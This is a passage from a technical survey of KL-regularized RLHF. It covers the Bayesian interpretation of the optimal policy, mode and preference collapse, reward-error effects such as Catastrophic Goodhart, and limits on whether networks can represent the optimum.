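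They tested the method on online shopping (WebShop), simulated science experiments (SciWorld) and Minecraft-style crafting tasks (TextCraft). Each score below is from the best of 15 runs, except in the single-run column.

| Benchmark | Model | Single run | Best of 15 | Agentic Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.113 | 0.403 | 0.488 |
| WebShop | GPT-5.1 | 0.171 | 0.519 | 0.543 |
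| SciWorld | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.250 | 0.616 | 0.673 |
| SciWorld | GPT-5.1 | 0.090 | 0.533 | 0.597 |
| TextCraft | GPT-4.1-mini | 0.432 | 0.728 | 0.852 |
| TextCraft | GPT-5.1 | 0.691 | 0.889 | 0.790 |

Most of the gain over a single run comes from having 15 attempts. Agentic Monte Carlo usually adds something, but on TextCraft GPT-5.1 did worse with it than with plain best-of-15. Hwang and colleagues suspect that GPT-5.1's short, confident runs gave the value network too little variety to learn from, and that the network therefore pruned good runs.

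They also compared the method with GRPO on SciWorld, using Qwen-2.5-3B for both. With 25 runs per task, sampling overtook the GRPO-trained model, whose scores they took from an earlier paper. The comparison shows that sampling can match training on reward, but not that either method's output follows π*, because the score is the reward of the best run.

### Updates in any order

Successive Bayesian updates multiply. Suppose developers optimize for a reward r₁ and reach the optimum exactly. They then make the result the new reference model and optimize for a second reward r₂ with the same β:

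π₁(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r₁(y)/β)

π₂(y) ∝ π₁(y) exp(r₂(y)/β) ∝ π₀(y) exp( (r₁(y) + r₂(y))/β )

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Training for r₂ first gives the same policy, since addition doesn't depend on order, and so does training once for r₁ + r₂. In the next table, the three responses receive a second reward that favors response 1, with β = 1 throughout.

| Response | π₀ | r₁ | r₂ | After r₁ only | After r₂ only | After both, in either order |
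|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 1 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.05 | 0.23 |

With exact updating, two developers who apply the same rewards in different orders end with the same model, so the order cannot be inferred from the final distribution.

The result holds only if each stage uses the previous stage's output as its reference model. If the second stage keeps the original π₀ as its reference, its optimum is π₀ exp(r₂/β)/Z. Only the last reward affects this optimum, so the order matters. The rewards must also be the same in both orders, and they won't be if developers retrain a reward model on the first stage's outputs before starting the second.

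Small errors can break the symmetry too, so the path independence of exact updates does not automatically carry over to approximate methods. Suppose each stage permanently loses any response whose probability falls below 0.1, perhaps because it rarely appears in the samples. Training for r₁ first loses nothing and ends at the distribution in the last column. Training for r₂ first lowers the probability of response 3 to 0.05, so that response is lost. Training for r₁ afterward cannot restore it, even though it has the highest reward under r₁, and the final probabilities are 0.67, 0.33 and 0.

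### How well the word "Bayesian" fits

With a binary reward, the Bayesian interpretation is exact in the limit as β approaches zero. Passing the check is an ordinary probabilistic event, and the optimal policy converges to the reference model's distribution conditioned on that event.

With a binary reward and a positive β, the update is still equivalent to conditioning on a response being accepted by a hypothetical, unreliable check. The check accepts every passing response and accepts a failing one with probability exp(−1/β), which is 13.5% at β = 0.5 and 1.2% at β = 0.228.

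Rewards learned from human preferences have a similar interpretation. In the reward model of Ziegler and colleagues, the probability that a labeler picks a response from a set is proportional to exp(r). Suppose the reference model generated a very large batch of responses and a labeler picked one. If the reward model is right, the pick would follow π₀ exp(r)/Z, the optimum at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the optimum describes the pick of ten labelers choosing independently from that batch, given that all ten chose the same response. Developers who choose β = 0.1 therefore count the evidence from one labeler's pick ten times, without having asked ten labelers.

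The main departure from Bayes' theorem is that developers set the strength of the update, through the penalty coefficient β. In an ordinary Bayesian analysis, the data determine that strength, and more observations make the posterior sharper. In RLHF, more human comparisons make the reward r more accurate but don't change β. A weak penalty corresponds to updating on an imaginary dataset that repeats each observation many times.

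Generalized Bayesian updating fits this case better. In 2016, Bissiri, Holmes and Walker set out a framework for revising beliefs with a loss function when no probability model of the data is available. The update multiplies the prior by exp(−w · loss), where w sets how strongly the loss counts. If the loss is −r and w is 1/β, this is the formula for π*.

Their argument for the exponential assumes coherence, meaning that updating on two pieces of information one after the other must give the same result as updating on both together. Suppose an update multiplies each probability by some function f of the reward. Coherence then requires f(r₁) f(r₂) = f(r₁ + r₂), and the only well-behaved positive functions with this property are exponentials. The order-independence described in the previous section is therefore both the reason for the formula's exponential form and a consequence of it.

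Under generalized updating, π* still depends only on π₀, r and β, which is the property that matters for training. But we can no longer claim that π* is what a rational observer would believe after seeing the data. Choosing w is a known difficulty of this approach, and here that means choosing β.

### Inference about luck

Applying the formula to whole sequences also changes the probabilities of events outside the model's control, as Zhang's coin-flip counterexample showed. In the Bayesian reading, conditioning on success updates beliefs about luck, which can lead an agent to prefer the worse action.

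In the earlier example at β = 0.1, the safe token always earned 0.5, and the risky one earned 1 with probability 0.1 under the reference model. The optimum selected the risky token 94% of the time because the model also wrote the second token and could favor the one that earned 1.

Now suppose an outside program picks the second token at random. Multiplying the probability of each complete sequence by exp(r/β) still gives the risky option a probability of 94%. But the program's random picks succeed only one time in ten, so an agent following this policy would earn an average of 0.125, less than half of the 0.3 that the untrained model earns. The correct optimum reweights only the agent's own choice, so it selects the safe option 98% of the time and earns an average of 0.49.

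Korbak described the error in a comment on another researcher's proposal. Naive inference in Levine's framework optimizes over the environment's behavior as well as the policy, so the agent acts as if the best next state will always occur, however improbable it is. He noted that the rest of Levine's tutorial deals with this problem. To correct the error, one holds the environment's probabilities fixed and lets the approximation vary only the agent's.

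Agentic Monte Carlo doesn't make this repair. Hwang and colleagues treat the environment's behavior as part of the policy and define the posterior over whole sequences of states. This makes no difference in a deterministic environment, but in a random one the posterior favors lucky runs as well as skillful ones. Scoring the best of 15 runs does the same. That is fine for a user who can try a task many times and keep the best result, but an agent that gets only one attempt needs a policy that accounts for the environment's actual probabilities.

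### The dispute over the prior

The online discussion of the paper centered on why anyone should want to stay close to the reference model, a question the mathematics leaves open.

One commenter accepted the distinction between modeling and inference but not the argument for a spread-out target. He argued that the best action is rarely random, so training should usually aim for a policy that always gives the output that looks best. If a user wants ten different attempts at a problem, he thought training should reward variety directly, for instance by scoring each attempt on the assumption that the earlier ones failed. He saw staying close to web text as a shortcut. He valued the KL penalty mainly because it keeps the policy exploring and slows its change enough for the reward model to keep up.

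Korbak replied that web text may already be roughly in line with human preferences, so training only needs to adjust the distribution of that text slightly. If so, the reward model only has to be accurate on text similar to web text, and the prior supplies part of what the reward model would otherwise have to learn. He added that a good Bayesian shouldn't trust the reward model blindly.

Another participant defended staying close for different reasons. If people cannot learn to give reliable feedback on hard questions, such as whether a model is telling the truth, staying close to existing data limits the damage bad feedback can do. And if people want a good predictor of the world, the value lies in the original distribution, and feedback should only select part of it.

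A third view was that almost any method that raises reward while limiting change would work at the modest amounts of optimization then in use, with or without an explicit KL term. Korbak agreed this was plausible but said most such methods contain an implicit KL penalty and so still update a prior.

The disagreement comes down to what the reward leaves out. Taking logarithms of the formula gives

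log π*(y) = log π₀(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

The reference model and the reward each contribute one term. If the reward recorded everything people cared about, including variety, the reference model's term would add nothing useful and β should be as small as possible. Actual reward models are far from this. Korbak and colleagues cite two RLHF studies in which labelers agreed with one another only 68% and 72% of the time. These figures show that the reward is incomplete, but not that web text supplies what is missing. For some purposes it plainly doesn't, since the same paper begins by noting that models learn to produce offensive and dishonest text from it.

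Korbak also conceded that the answer depends on the use. For an agent that acts in the world, collapse onto the best action in each situation may be what one wants, and closeness to the original distribution has only instrumental value. But closeness may matter in itself for a system that answers questions from its knowledge of human writing.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) treats a pretrained language model as a predictor of text and examines how to get useful and safe work from it by conditioning, that is, by asking what text would follow given certain observations. The result of Korbak and colleagues matters here because it offers a way to count RLHF as conditioning. If the trained model is π*, feedback has selected a part of the predictor's distribution rather than built something new with aims of its own.

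The equivalence holds only in the limit, after enough training steps to converge, and how quickly large models converge was an open question. Practical KL penalties may also be much weaker than a faithful update on the feedback would require. With a graded reward, "this text earned a high score" may not correspond to any observation about the world that the predictor models.

Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary. It takes the reward model as given, although a trained policy can exploit the reward model's errors. It offers little guidance on choices such as hyperparameters. It also doesn't explain why expected reward rises roughly in proportion to the square root of KL(π‖π₀) during an RLHF run, a regularity that Bai and colleagues reported in 2022.

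The formula for π* does produce a square root under a simple assumption. If the rewards of the reference model's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then multiplying by exp(r/β) raises the average reward by σ²/β, at a KL cost of σ²/(2β²). Eliminating β gives

gain in reward = σ √(2 KL)

For other reward distributions, the same relation holds approximately when the divergence is small. But this curve connects the optima for different values of β, while Bai and colleagues measured a policy as it trained. The two curves coincide only if the policy partway through training is close to the optimum for some larger β, and the formula for the optimum doesn't guarantee that.

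## What the optimum itself prescribes

A trained model can be repetitive or wrong because the optimum is, or because training missed the optimum. To tell the two apart, we can compare the model with the odds that the formula prescribes between any two responses a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π₀(a)/π₀(b)] · exp( (r(a) − r(b))/β )

### Equal rewards and small gaps

Suppose a mathematics problem has two correct solutions, one common and one rare. The reference model gives the common solution 9% of the time, the rare one 1% of the time, and a wrong answer otherwise. Correct solutions earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0. At β = 0.1, the optimum gives the common solution about 90% of the time, the rare one about 10%, and a wrong answer less than 0.05%. The odds between the two correct solutions stay at 9 to 1 for any choice of β.

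Unequal rewards lead to a different result. Suppose two essays earn 0.80 and 0.81, and the reference model writes the lower-scoring one 999 times as often as the other. The table includes only these two responses.

| β | Factor exp(0.01/β) | Share of the higher-scoring essay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.1% |
| 0.01 | 2.7 | 0.3% |
| 0.002 | 148 | 13% |
| 0.001 | 22,026 | 96% |
| 0.0005 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 99.9998% |

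The two essays are equally likely when the reward gap equals β times the logarithm of the reference odds, here at β ≈ 0.00145. Above that value, the essay the reference model makes more likely remains more likely, and below it the essay with the higher reward does. At β = 0.001, a reward gap of 0.01 is enough to reverse reference odds of 999 to 1, even though a gap that small may well be smaller than the reward model's error.

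### The case that the target is the problem

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings specify a target with little variety. They call a target multimodal if every high-reward response has a high probability. The optimum fails this test in two common situations. With graded rewards and β = 0.001, a value they describe as commonly used, a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds in favor of the higher-reward response by e¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7 × 10⁴³. With pass-or-fail rewards, the correct responses keep their relative odds from the reference model, however lopsided. Both results are properties of the optimum itself, so even perfect optimization with unlimited computing power would not change them.

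Graded rewards are worse for variety because the optimum destroys variety that the reference model had. With pass-or-fail rewards, the optimum keeps the reference model's variety among correct responses and adds none, so "collapse" is accurate only if the reference model already strongly favored one correct response.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested the odds formula on a policy that chooses among 100 tokens. Two groups of tokens had high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0. The 1.0 group was less likely under the reference model, with log-probabilities of about −5.95 against −4.05. The formula predicts that the preferred group changes at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132. After 3,000 gradient steps, the trained policies preferred the 0.75 group at β = 0.15 and the 1.0 group at β = 0.10.

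If the penalty is instead the forward KL divergence from the reference model, the optimum becomes βπ₀(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant larger than any reward, set so that the probabilities add to one. Responses with equal rewards still keep their reference odds, so the difficulty remains. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute forward KL's reputation for covering all the modes of a distribution to problems where the model class is too limited to match the target.

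### Equalizing the good responses

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that all good responses become equally likely under the optimum. Developers choose a threshold for a good response. In each batch, the program finds the good response z that the reference model considers most likely, and gives every good response y the reward

r(z) + β( log π₀(z) − log π₀(y) )

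Other rewards stay the same. Multiplying π₀(y) by exp(new reward/β) gives π₀(z) exp(r(z)/β), which is the same for every good response. In the mathematics example at β = 0.1, the rare solution's reward rises from 1 to 1.22, and the optimum produces each correct solution almost exactly half the time.

GX-Chen and colleagues first tried MARA on a task with only two correct answers. They asked Qwen2.5-3B for a random integer that is either 1 or 2, and rewarded both equally if the format was right. With ordinary KL-regularized training, across a range of β values and seeds, all but one of the successful runs ended up giving a single answer. In most of them it was 1, which was more likely under the base model. With MARA, many runs gave both answers about equally often.

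This experiment is weaker evidence against the target than it looks. The formula keeps the base model's odds between the two answers, so it cannot produce a model that always answers 2 when the base model prefers 1. The runs that settled on 2 must have missed the optimum, probably because of training dynamics.

In the next test, on open-ended chat, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B against one reward model and scored it on new prompts with another. They also compared the model's ten responses to each prompt with one another. RLOO in the table is a policy gradient method whose baseline for each response is the average reward of the other responses in its group.

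| Method | Training reward | Reward on new prompts | Semantic diversity | Distinct ideas per ten responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.94 | 1.17 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 14.80 | 1.32 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 15.56 | 1.28 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 15.42 | 1.45 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, forward KL | 15.33 | 1.60 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA scored better on new prompts with almost no loss in training reward. The evidence on variety is mixed. Semantic diversity fell under every method. The standard errors for distinct ideas are about 0.25, so only the forward-KL version is clearly ahead of RLOO on that measure.

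In chemistry, they added MARA to REINVENT, an established algorithm for designing drug molecules. The reward combined simulated binding to a target protein with drug-likeness and ease of synthesis, and each run could evaluate it up to 10,000 times. In four comparisons, covering two versions of the task and two quality thresholds, MARA found between 4% and 12% more unique high-reward molecules than REINVENT alone. In one comparison, the average rose from 1,614 to 1,796, with a standard deviation of 407 across REINVENT's five runs. A broader measure of structural variety was roughly unchanged in three comparisons and fell from 67 to 59 in the other.

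MARA's exact target also has a fault when applied to text, because it gives the same probability to every string above the threshold. A correct answer can follow any of a vast number of explanations, most of them long and odd, and each combination counts as a separate response. The exact optimum would therefore mostly produce strings that the reference model would almost never write. The experiments support taking some steps toward this target, but they don't support reaching it.

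### When the penalty does prevent collapse

Korbak and colleagues held that the KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) reaches the same conclusion formally, arguing that the policy "cannot collapse to a deterministic or low-support distribution" because the optimum gives nonzero probability to every action that has nonzero probability under the reference model. But that probability can be too small to matter. In the last row of the essay table, the essay that was much more likely under the reference model would appear about twice in a million samples from the optimum.

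How far the optimum can lower a response's probability depends on the size of β relative to the differences in reward. If Δ is the gap between the highest and lowest rewards, no response's probability can fall below exp(−Δ/β) times its original value. With Δ = 1, that limit is 37% of the original at β = 1, about one part in 22,000 at β = 0.1, and effectively zero at β = 0.001. So Korbak and colleagues are right when β is comparable to the differences in reward, and GX-Chen and colleagues when it is far smaller.

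Pass-or-fail rewards give a stronger guarantee. Passing responses have the largest weight, exp(1/β), and Z is an average of the weights, so Z can't exceed exp(1/β). Every passing response is therefore at least as likely under the optimum as under the reference model, for every β. So the optimum is at least as likely as the reference model to solve a given problem in k attempts, for any k.

This helps distinguish effects of the optimum from failures to reach it. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet et al., 2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning's gains in single-attempt success often shrink, and sometimes reverse, when models get many attempts. The optimum can explain the shrinking, since the reference model also does well with many attempts. But it can't explain a reversal on the problems used for training. If training makes a model less likely to solve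 one of those problems in 100 attempts, the model has not reached the optimum.

### Other ways to change the target

Matrenok and colleagues also derive the optimum when developers reward success in at least one of k attempts, a measure known as pass@k, and keep the same KL penalty. For pass-or-fail rewards, the formula survives with a different penalty strength for each prompt:

β_eff = β / ( k(1 − q)^(k−1) )

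Here q is the pass rate of the new optimum, which the reference pass rate p determines through

k(1 − q)^(k−1) = β [ log(q/(1 − q)) − log(p/(1 − p)) ]

Solving this numerically for β = 0.5 gives the following pass rates on a single attempt.

| Reference pass rate | Ordinary optimum (k = 1) | Optimum for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 24% |
| 10% | 45% | 40% |
| 90% | 98.5% | 90.1% |

Rewarding the best of four attempts moves effort from easy problems to hard ones. Within a given problem, it doesn't favor rare correct solutions over common ones, because the optimum still multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor.

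*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of its outcome. Without a KL penalty, the update stops changing the probabilities when they are proportional to the rewards. Three outcomes with rewards of 0, 1 and 2 would get probabilities of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, and equal rewards would get equal probabilities. Because the method estimates probabilities from how often each final outcome appears in a group of samples, it can treat many wordings of one answer as a single outcome, which MARA does not do. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO concentrated on one region, while the modified version recovered all four.

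Other proposals change the reference model or the measure of divergence. *SAGE* (2026) reshapes the reference distribution with a guide function and reports gains on mathematics problems, both when the model gets one attempt and when it gets several. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li et al., 2026) uses divergences that need samples only from the initial policy and reports similar gains on mathematics and database queries. *Beyond Mode Collapse* trains a policy to match a target distribution directly and reports a quality score of 43.9% on a text benchmark, compared with 40.1% for GRPO.

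### Preference collapse

Many prompts have no correct answer, and people disagree about them. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that a model should reproduce the mix of human preferences in such cases, and that the KL-regularized optimum generally doesn't. Their criticism concerns only the optimum itself, because they assume that the network can represent any distribution, that training finds the exact optimum and that the reward model captures human preferences perfectly.

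Xiao and colleagues want the policy to give each response the same probability that a labeler has of choosing it in the standard preference model:

π(y) = exp(r(y)) / Σ exp(r(y′)), summed over all responses y′

The KL-regularized optimum differs from this because it multiplies by π₀ and divides the reward by β. Suppose A and B are the only possible responses, and 70% of people prefer A while 30% prefer B. The optimum gives A the following shares.

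| Share of A under the reference model | β = 1 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 95.5% | 99.998% |
| 50% | 70% | 99.98% |
| 10% | 21% | 99.8% |

At β = 1, the optimum matches people's preferences only if the reference model is indifferent between A and B. If the reference model strongly favors B, the minority's choice, the optimum still produces B more often than A. At β = 0.1, the optimum almost never produces B, whatever the reference model preferred. Xiao and colleagues call this extreme result preference collapse. They add that stopping training early can't fully remove the bias, because the training target is itself biased.

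To find a remedy, they ask which penalty would make the matching policy optimal. Suppose the objective adds a term R(π(y)) to each response's reward. Setting the derivative with respect to π(y) to a constant, and requiring the solution to match preferences for every possible reward, gives a differential equation:

πR″ + 2R′ + 1/π = 0

Apart from terms that don't affect the optimum, its only solution is R = −log π. The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, a measure of how spread out the policy's probabilities are. Developers would therefore maximize reward plus entropy, with no reference model and no adjustable β. This is the same as using a uniform reference model with β = 1.

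The remedy failed when applied directly to text. Perplexity measures how improbable a text's tokens are on average, and lower values usually mean more natural writing. OPT-1.3B had a perplexity of 2,344 with the entropy term, compared with about 7 under the ordinary KL penalty. Nearly all possible strings of tokens are nonsense, and the reward model doesn't score them low enough to offset their number. Ordinary RLHF avoids this problem because the reference model gives nonsense very low probability.

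Xiao and colleagues then restricted the entropy term to responses that resemble natural language and penalized all others heavily. The KL divergence between the trained policy and the preferences implied by the reward model fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B, so both models still fell short of an exact match.

One reply comes from the Bayesian reading, which treats the optimum at β = 1 as a labeler's pick from text written by the reference model. The optimum reflects labelers' preferences, but only among the responses that model produces. Whether that counts as bias depends on whether the reference model's frequencies carry useful information. They do when they keep out nonsense, but probably don't when they reflect which opinions are common on the web.

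The matching policy also depends on how many ways each opinion can be phrased. Suppose people are evenly divided between tea and coffee, and the model can recommend tea in nine phrasings and coffee in one, all with equal rewards. The matching policy gives each phrasing the same probability, so it recommends tea 90% of the time. Matching the mix of opinions would require treating phrasings of the same opinion as one response.

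### Errors in the reward

The measured reward is r = V + X, where V is the true quality of a response and X is the error. The optimum multiplies the reference probability by exp(V/β) · exp(X/β), so error affects the probability exactly as much as quality does. At β = 0.05, overrating a response by 0.2 multiplies its odds against an equally good, accurately scored response by about 55.

True quality can still rise as β falls, even when the measured reward overstates the improvement. For example, if V and X are independent and normally distributed under the reference model, with standard deviations σ_V and σ_X, the optimum raises average quality by σ_V²/β and average error by σ_X²/β.

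*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that the outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, that is, if e^(sx) · P(X > x) goes to infinity as x grows, for every positive s. If the measured reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and a KL divergence from the reference model arbitrarily close to zero. If the true quality V is not heavy-tailed, its average under these policies approaches its average under the reference model.

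The proof constructs such policies:

1. Shift the rewards so that their average under the reference model is zero, then choose a high threshold t and a constant c.
2. Raise the total probability of responses with rewards above t to c/t, keeping their relative probabilities, and scale down all the others.
3. The average reward is now about c or more, because a fraction c/t of the responses earn more than t.
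4. The KL cost is at most about (c/t) · log(1/P(r > t)). With a heavy tail, that logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as t increases.

For instance, let P(r > t) be 1/t³, and take c = 10 and t = 1,000,000. One response in 100,000 now has a reward above t, which raises the average reward by about 15 and the KL divergence by about 0.0003 nats. If the tail were exponential, with P(r > t) = e⁻ᵗ, moving the same amount of probability above t would raise the average reward by about 10 and the KL divergence by about 10 nats.

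In the heavy-tailed case, Z, the average of exp(r/β) under the reference model, is infinite for every β. J then has no maximum and the closed-form optimum doesn't exist, which is why the derivation needed rewards with an upper limit. A model with a limited response length has finitely many responses, so its rewards are bounded and Z is finite. But Z may still come almost entirely from a few responses with huge errors.

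Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and one based on Pythia 1.4B. Starling's rewards for 16,000 responses written by Llama 7B-chat were close to normally distributed, as were the Pythia model's rewards for random tokens. It was unclear whether Starling's rewards for random tokens were heavy-tailed. When they searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards, they found only modest rewards, in sequences that Llama was extremely unlikely to write. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would add 13.35 nats of KL divergence from Llama and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

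The theorem describes a danger that did not appear in these reward models. However, light-tailed rewards suggest, but do not prove, that the errors are light-tailed, and the search covered only a tiny part of the possible sequences. The theorem shows only that bad policies with high J exist. Whether training finds one depends on the training dynamics, and a policy trained on its own samples may never generate a response with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸. Clipping the reward removes the heavy tail, but it can distort tasks like stock trading, where extreme gains and losses matter.

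Light-tailed errors don't guarantee a good result either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality rises without limit as β goes to zero if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality itself is light-tailed but unbounded. They doubt that errors are independent of quality in practice. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in 2023 that true quality fell when they optimized too hard against small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors there depended on quality.

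One example shows how dependence between error and quality can matter. Quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Responses within one standard deviation of the average have random scoring errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses are scored accurately. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality. Yet as β falls, the formula gives nearly all the probability to responses in this middle range with large positive errors. The measured reward keeps rising, while true quality levels off at one standard deviation above the reference model's average.

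## Whether a network can represent the optimum

π* is the best of all probability distributions over responses. A network can produce only some of these distributions, one for each setting of its parameters, and π* may not be among them. Statisticians call this misspecification.

J is concave over the set of all distributions: the J of a mixture of two policies is at least the same weighted average of their Js. J therefore has no lower peaks where a search could get stuck. This guarantee doesn't carry over to a network, because often no parameter setting produces the mixture of two distributions that the network can represent. J can then have several separate peaks.

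Among the policies the network can represent, the best is still the one with the smallest reverse KL divergence to π*. Dymetman distinguishes the misspecification gap, which is between π* and this best policy, from the optimization gap, which is between this best policy and the one training finds.

### Why the next token can be hard to compute

Under π*, the probability of the next token depends on soft values, which average exp(r/β) over every way the reference model might finish the response. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of such a calculation, the probability that a sequence of fixed length ends in the word "love". Checking a finished sequence only requires looking at its last word, but computing the probability requires a sum over all sequences that end that way. For 24 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, there are more than 10¹⁰⁸ of them.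 The sum would be easy to compute if the model chose every token independently, but such a model would represent language poorly.

An ordinary language model makes its next-token probabilities add to one at every step, so the probabilities of whole sequences also add to one. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) contrasts this with energy-based models, which only give each whole sequence a weight. For π*, the weight of a finished response is easy to compute, but the next-token probabilities may not be. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) likewise notes that exact conditioning over complete sequences can be hard even when evaluating the next token is easy.

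Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, proved that some distributions of this kind are out of reach for any ordinary language model of reasonable size. Their example uses logical formulas whose variables are true or false. Each string is a formula, encoded in 0s and 1s, followed by an assignment of values that makes the formula true. For instance, the assignment 1101 satisfies

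(A₁ or not A₂ or A₃) and (A₁ or not A₄)

A string of n symbols has weight (1/3)ⁿ⁺¹. The resulting distribution is the filtered model for a very simple reference model that writes 0, writes 1 or stops at each step, each with probability 1/3. The check is also simple, because a short program can test whether an assignment satisfies a formula.

Of the 16 possible assignments for the formula above, 11 pass, and 8 of those begin with 1. After this formula, the filtered model therefore writes 1 with probability 8/11. A formula with 300 variables has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ assignments, and no known method avoids a search that can grow exponentially. The proof links the next-token probability to this search:

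1. Take any formula φ and form a new one: "A₁ is false, or φ is true of the remaining variables."
2. The new formula always has satisfying assignments that begin with 0. It has some that begin with 1 only if φ can be satisfied.
3. After the new formula, the filtered model therefore gives 1 a positive probability exactly when φ can be satisfied.
4. A network that computed this probability would solve the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete: solutions are easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find.

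Lin and colleagues conclude that a network whose size and running time grow only polynomially with string length can't match this distribution, however much data and computation go into training it. The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly, which most complexity theorists believe. Under the same assumption, such networks can't even approximate the next-token probabilities of some distributions to within a constant factor.

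The obstacle is smaller for π* at a fixed β than for the filtered model. With pass-or-fail rewards, exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), so we can estimate a soft value by sampling completions from the reference model. The number needed depends on β, not on the length of the response. At β = 0.1, about two million completions always suffice for a typical error of 10%. At β = 0.001, the same bound exceeds 10⁴³⁴. A network would still have to do the equivalent of this sampling within its computation for each token.

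Lin and colleagues also describe ways around this limit. If a model writes intermediate text before its answer, its distribution over answers, summed over all possible intermediate texts, can be one that no ordinary model could produce directly. Text written after the answer doesn't have this effect. Reasoning models write out their work first, so the limit may not apply to their final answers. But the KL penalty usually covers the work as well as the answer, so matching π* means matching the joint distribution of both.

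The theorem concerns specially constructed distributions and ever longer strings. Lin and colleagues don't know whether most easily checked languages cause the same problem. Dymetman reports a suspicion in the literature that even checking for one particular word can produce a filtered model that a network can't represent.

### A model that cannot carry a token forward

Dymetman built an example small enough to compute exactly. The vocabulary has three tokens, 0, 1 and 2, and every response is three tokens long, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence passes if its first and last tokens are the same, and nine sequences pass. The reference model's probabilities are randomly generated and depend on all earlier tokens, and its responses pass 35% of the time.

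The policy is a bigram model, in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before it. The third token therefore depends on the first only through the second. One bigram model can always generate 020 and another can always generate 121, but any bigram model that generates both also generates 021 and 120.

For each β, Dymetman ran 8,000 steps of gradient ascent on J and computed every average over all 27 sequences, so there was no sampling error.

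| β | Entropy in nats | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%), 020 (1.7%), 010 (0.5%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 000 (99.6%) |

As β falls, the pass rate rises to nearly 100% and entropy falls far below the filtered model's value of about 2.0. Dymetman also measured total variation distance, the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into another. The policy's distance from the filtered model first shrinks, as failing sequences lose probability, then grows to 0.67. The forward KL divergence from the filtered model rises throughout, to about 6.3 nats.

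The bigram class contains much closer approximations. One has a total variation distance of about 0.37, and another has a forward KL divergence of 1.02 nats but passes only 39% of the time. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight random reference models and found the same pattern. At β = 0.02, the average total variation distance was 0.70, while the best bigram models he could find averaged 0.36. Unlike in ordinary training, the reference model in this setup lies outside the policy's class.

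### Why a small β favors concentrated policies

Dymetman's explanation starts from the difference in J between two policies:

J(π′) − J(π) = (pass rate of π′ − pass rate of π) − β( KL(π′‖π₀) − KL(π‖π₀) )

1. As β falls, the KL term shrinks. A policy with a higher pass rate eventually has the higher J, however far it is from the reference model.
2. The filtered model would still win at a small enough β, but it may not be available.
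3. A next-token model can easily memorize one passing answer, because it only has to make one token very likely at each step. To reproduce the filtered model, it needs the right probabilities at every point where the answers branch.
4. The available policies with the highest pass rates therefore tend to concentrate on a few answers, and maximizing J at a small β leads toward them.

His earlier example with five responses illustrates the first step. One policy passes 93% of the time and has a total variation distance of 0.07 from the filtered model. Another passes 98% of the time, but it gives the same response 88% of the time and has a distance of 0.54. When β is below about 0.064, the second policy has the higher J.

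Dymetman calls the general conclusion "a qualitative prediction" because it rests partly on observations about what is easy for next-token models. His experiment supports it only in part. A bigram model that always passes can generate at most three of the nine passing sequences, one for each middle token, because its last token depends only on the middle one. So at small β, restricting the policy to bigram models makes it lose most of the correct answers.

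The bigram class doesn't force the policy to collapse to one sequence. A bigram model can pick a first token and copy it twice, which always passes the filter. The sequences 000, 111 and 222 make up about 51% of the filtered model, so if the copying model keeps their reference odds, its KL divergence from the reference model is log(1/(0.35 × 0.51)), or 1.7 nats. The sequence 000 alone makes up about 33% of the filtered model, so a policy that always writes it has a KL divergence of 2.2 nats. Both policies always pass, so the copying model has the higher J at every β. (Finite parameters can only approach these two policies, but they can come close enough for the comparison to hold.) The run at β = 0.2 came close to the copying model, but the runs at β = 0.1 and below ended near the single sequence, and that further loss of variety is an optimization gap. Dymetman saw a similar collapse with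 a policy class that does contain the target.

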